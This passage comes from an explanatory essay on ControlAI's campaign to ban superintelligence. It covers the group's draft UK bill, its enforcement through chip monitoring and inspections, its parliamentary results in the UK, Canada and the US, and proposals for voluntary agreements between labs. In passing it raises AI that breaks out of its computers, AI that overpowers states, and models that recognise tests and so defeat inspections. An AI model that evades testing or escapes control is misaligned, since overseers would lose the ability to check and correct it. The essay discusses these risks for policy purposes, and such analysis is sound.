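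The rule has to cover both labs, though. If only one has to be careful, that lab gets 16 while its rival gets 64. ControlAI therefore wants a ban that covers American companies, foreign adversaries such as China, and non-state groups. It doesn't support a moratorium on AI data centres, because it thinks that wouldn't deal with the risk of extinction.

### The plan and the bill

ControlAI's policy plan, *A Narrow Path*, came out in October 2024, the same month as *The Compendium*. Its first goal is to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. During that time, governments would forbid AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the computers it runs on, and AI whose limits its makers can't state in advance. They would also require licenses for the most capable general systems. An international system would then keep rivalry between states from undermining these rules.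 Researchers would try to build much more powerful AI that people could control only after that system was in place. The rule that makers must know their AI's limits would turn Conjecture's research aim of building "boundable" systems into a legal duty.

The Direct Institutional Plan, from March 2025, is ControlAI's method for getting such rules passed. It is described in a 2026 EA Forum evaluation by lgonza and another member of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. ControlAI drafts specific policies, briefs lawmakers, officials, journalists and civil society groups directly, and asks each of them to take a public position. Miotti says this works without insider contacts because staff repeat and improve the same briefing. He also expects each lawmaker who signs to make the next one easier to persuade, even in another country.

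The most detailed version of the ban is ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law for the UK. It defines a superintelligence as any AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police. Anyone who tried to build one, or recklessly risked building one, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order its models destroyed.

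A ban is too late once an AI can overpower the police, so the draft also restricts the steps towards building one. It sets the same maximum penalties for letting AI do AI research largely on its own, which *The Compendium* expects to lead from AGI to superintelligence. Developers would have to take precautions against making their models better at hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money or developing dangerous technology without human direction. A company that had deliberately worked towards superintelligence couldn't defend itself by showing that it had followed a voluntary safety framework.

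These restrictions cover much more than superintelligence. A model that is better at writing software will usually be better at finding flaws in it too, so ordinary progress in coding could count as progress in hacking. The draft requires ministers to explain why their precautions restrict no more than the danger requires. Even so, a company would probably struggle to train a much stronger general model in Britain without breaking the law.

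### Could anyone enforce it?

The draft's monitoring starts with chips, because training a frontier model takes a great many and a government can count them. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it, how much they use and, if the supplier knows, for what purpose. Inspectors could enter a data centre, run a company's models themselves and bar the company from watching the tests.

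Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can find out what the chips are computing, because the same chips can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model. A hidden project would also need fewer chips as training methods improved. The inspectors' tests of models would be unreliable if the models could recognise that they were being tested.

The penalty is much less effective when the chance of getting caught is low. If inspectors catch half of the labs that go fast, the penalty in the two-lab example has to exceed 33 instead of 16.5. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 165, which is more than the whole prize. Life in prison might still deter an executive at those odds, but a fine of a tenth of turnover probably wouldn't deter a company that expected to dominate every industry.

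ControlAI (2026) proposes enforcing the ban on superintelligence with tools that states already use against nuclear proliferation, including inspections, sanctions and shared monitoring. Those tools have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop North Korea from building its own. On Leahy's account, a single superintelligence could kill everyone, so the ban would eventually have to work better than nuclear controls have. Even a ban that only delayed superintelligence could be worthwhile, because researchers would have more time to learn how to control it.

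Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that stopping is unworkable. If one company stopped, he argued, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He would rather deny those countries advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build more carefully.

Leahy answers that no country can win this race. If he is right, China has as much reason to want a ban as the United States does. But a government that doubts him has a reason to cheat, so any government that suspects others of doubting him has a reason not to sign. ControlAI accepts that a critical mass of countries would first have to take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. Its draft law would require the UK to seek an agreement that included ways to induce other countries to join.

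Amodei's alternative has a similar weakness. A lead over China helps safety only if the leading companies use the extra time to work on it, and they are racing each other.

A ban would also give a lot of power to whoever enforced it. Under the draft, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop work if they reasonably believed it was likely to break the law and might contribute to building a superintelligence. They could also give emergency orders to a company that had broken no law. Each emergency order would last at most six months, and renewing one would require a statement to Parliament. The ban would bind the government too, so ministers couldn't legally build a superintelligence in secret, but the government would be policing itself.

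Miotti concedes that the coalition behind a ban might include people who would go on to ban other technologies. He would consider that a bad outcome, but better than extinction. He thinks a ban would need constant upkeep as technology improved. He is unsure whether people should ever build superintelligence under better institutions, but he thinks a global ban has to come first.

### What the campaigns have achieved

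ControlAI began contacting UK lawmakers in December 2024 and reported 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. They signed a statement warning that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and calling for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement doesn't call for a ban, so lawmakers who preferred licences or compulsory testing could also sign it.

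Critics on the forum where Miotti writes have accused ControlAI's leaders of deception and of deliberately conflating extinction risk with other concerns. Miotti replied that the leaders had spoken publicly about extinction for years and that lawmakers had backed campaigns that mention it explicitly. The UK statement supports his reply, since its first sentence is about extinction, though it is much less explicit about the remedy.

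The House of Lords held two short debates in January 2026. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable and cited a warning from the head of MI5 (Hansard, 2026). On 29 January, Lord Hunt asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence and thanked ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). In debates of this kind, members question a minister but don't vote.

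ControlAI then helped the Labour MP Alex Sobel draft an amendment, NC12, to a government bill on cyber security. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes it as a last resort that would let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency. MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru backed it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that when the bill returned to the Commons on 16 June 2026, MPs voted on three amendments and rejected them all. NC12 wasn't one of the three, and the bill passed its third reading.

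NC12 would have done little about the danger Leahy fears most. The text in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) limits the emergency power to incidents involving AI that a substantial number of people in the UK, or providers of essential services, can already use. The power would not cover a model that escaped from its developer before release.

Sobel introduced ControlAI's much stronger bill as a private member's bill on 8 September. He told the Commons that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the same day that the government had declined to back the bill but was considering narrower measures on national security. Private member's bills very rarely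 become law. Sobel also wants Britain to raise the subject when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

In Canada, the campaign got a parliamentary hearing sooner and made larger demands. Leahy and Alfour testified about extinction risk to the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025. Miotti followed in March 2026, and in April Leahy spoke to the Senate committee on transport and communications. ControlAI credits its own work for the hearings, where researchers outside the group, including David Krueger, also spoke.

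The Canadian campaign that followed in June asks the country to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. The signatories listed in AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* include Liberals, Conservatives and a Bloc Québécois MP who signed on behalf of his party's members. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* puts the total at more than 30 lawmakers, far fewer than in the UK, but all have endorsed an international ban.

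Most of what ControlAI reports from the United States is activity rather than results. By March 2026, it had briefed more than 90 US congressional offices, and 279 lawmakers across all the countries where it works. It has also helped people send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. In Germany, it has one staff member and reports briefings but no hearings or bills.

On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill in Congress to ban superintelligence. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. When it was unveiled, the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress,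 and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it didn't pass before that Congress's term ends in January 2027.

The public record doesn't show that ControlAI helped draft this bill, so on that evidence it can't take much credit for it. It did support a separate bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues, which would let regulators restrict or shut down a dangerous model, according to his office. But Lieu had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI began briefing lawmakers.

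The British and American bans also cover different systems. Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would ban any AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, including AGI. ControlAI's draft would ban only systems that could defeat the state, although its rules on research and dangerous skills would affect weaker ones. Countries would have to agree on one definition before inspectors could enforce a treaty.

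### How good is ControlAI's record?

The EA Forum evaluation compares ControlAI's recruitment of UK lawmakers with eight other British campaigns, on subjects from climate change to the European Union. It considers how many people each campaign recruited, how long that took, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. It concludes that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient of the campaigns examined. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament, no contacts there at the start and a subject that few politicians had heard of.

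The comparison looks less impressive for MPs alone. ControlAI's Westminster supporters were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so roughly 46 were MPs. The last two columns below are calculated from the evaluation's figures.

| Campaign | Lawmakers | Time taken | Lawmakers a year | MPs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 35 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
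| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

By this count, ControlAI recruited MPs no faster than Zero Hour. The People's Pledge recruited them much faster, though it had a sympathetic press and a majority of the public already on its side. The Big Ask had well over 100 staff, and its supporters only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion. ControlAI's result is still good for three people campaigning on an unfamiliar subject, but it isn't exceptional.

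The authors acknowledge that they aren't independent. ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community and are members of it, and ControlAI supplied much of the data and could comment on the draft. The authors also chose the campaigns for comparison. They published their work for criticism, and their table is detailed enough for a reader to reach a less flattering conclusion.

About half of the politicians who met ControlAI and didn't already support it went on to sign. That rate excludes those who never agreed to a meeting, and it doesn't show how supporters would vote if party leaders objected. Ministers, who largely decide which bills get time in Parliament, held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The authors caution that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because ControlAI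 concentrates on backbenchers.

The evaluation also recommends giving ControlAI more money, as one of the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. Its evidence doesn't establish this. To reduce the risk, signatures would have to lead to a law, the law to an international agreement, and the agreement to less dangerous AI. The Big Ask got as far as a law, the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI has so far obtained debates, hearings and bills.

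### Could the companies agree among themselves?

A milder remedy would be for AI companies to agree on limits themselves. Each could promise not to train a model above a certain level of ability until it had shown the others that its safeguards were adequate.

The companies wouldn't have to wait for a treaty. But ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence, while an agreement like this would allow it once a company had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

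They would also need a way to measure ability. Suppose they chose perplexity, the test of text prediction on which Leahy's copy of GPT-2 did badly. A company could stop improving its models' predictions and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Its models would then grow more capable while staying within the limit. Leahy would expect competitors to treat a voluntary rule this way.

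An agreement might still hold for a while if each company could see what the others were doing. Suppose the two labs in the example face the same choice every year, and each goes fast permanently once the other has done so. A lab that breaks the agreement gains 16.5 in the first year but loses 15 in every later year, so it is worse off overall by the third year. Fear of restarting the race could then keep both labs careful without government involvement.

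That works only while a company that breaks the agreement could lose out in later years. Leahy thinks the step from AGI to superintelligence might take a year or less. A lab that expected to win outright in that time wouldn't worry about its rival's response, so the agreement would be weakest when the companies were closest to superintelligence.

Governments could write the companies' limits into law and send in inspectors. This would address Leahy's complaint that companies can abandon their own promises. But someone would still have to decide which safeguards were adequate for a superintelligence, and Leahy thinks nobody knows how to control one.
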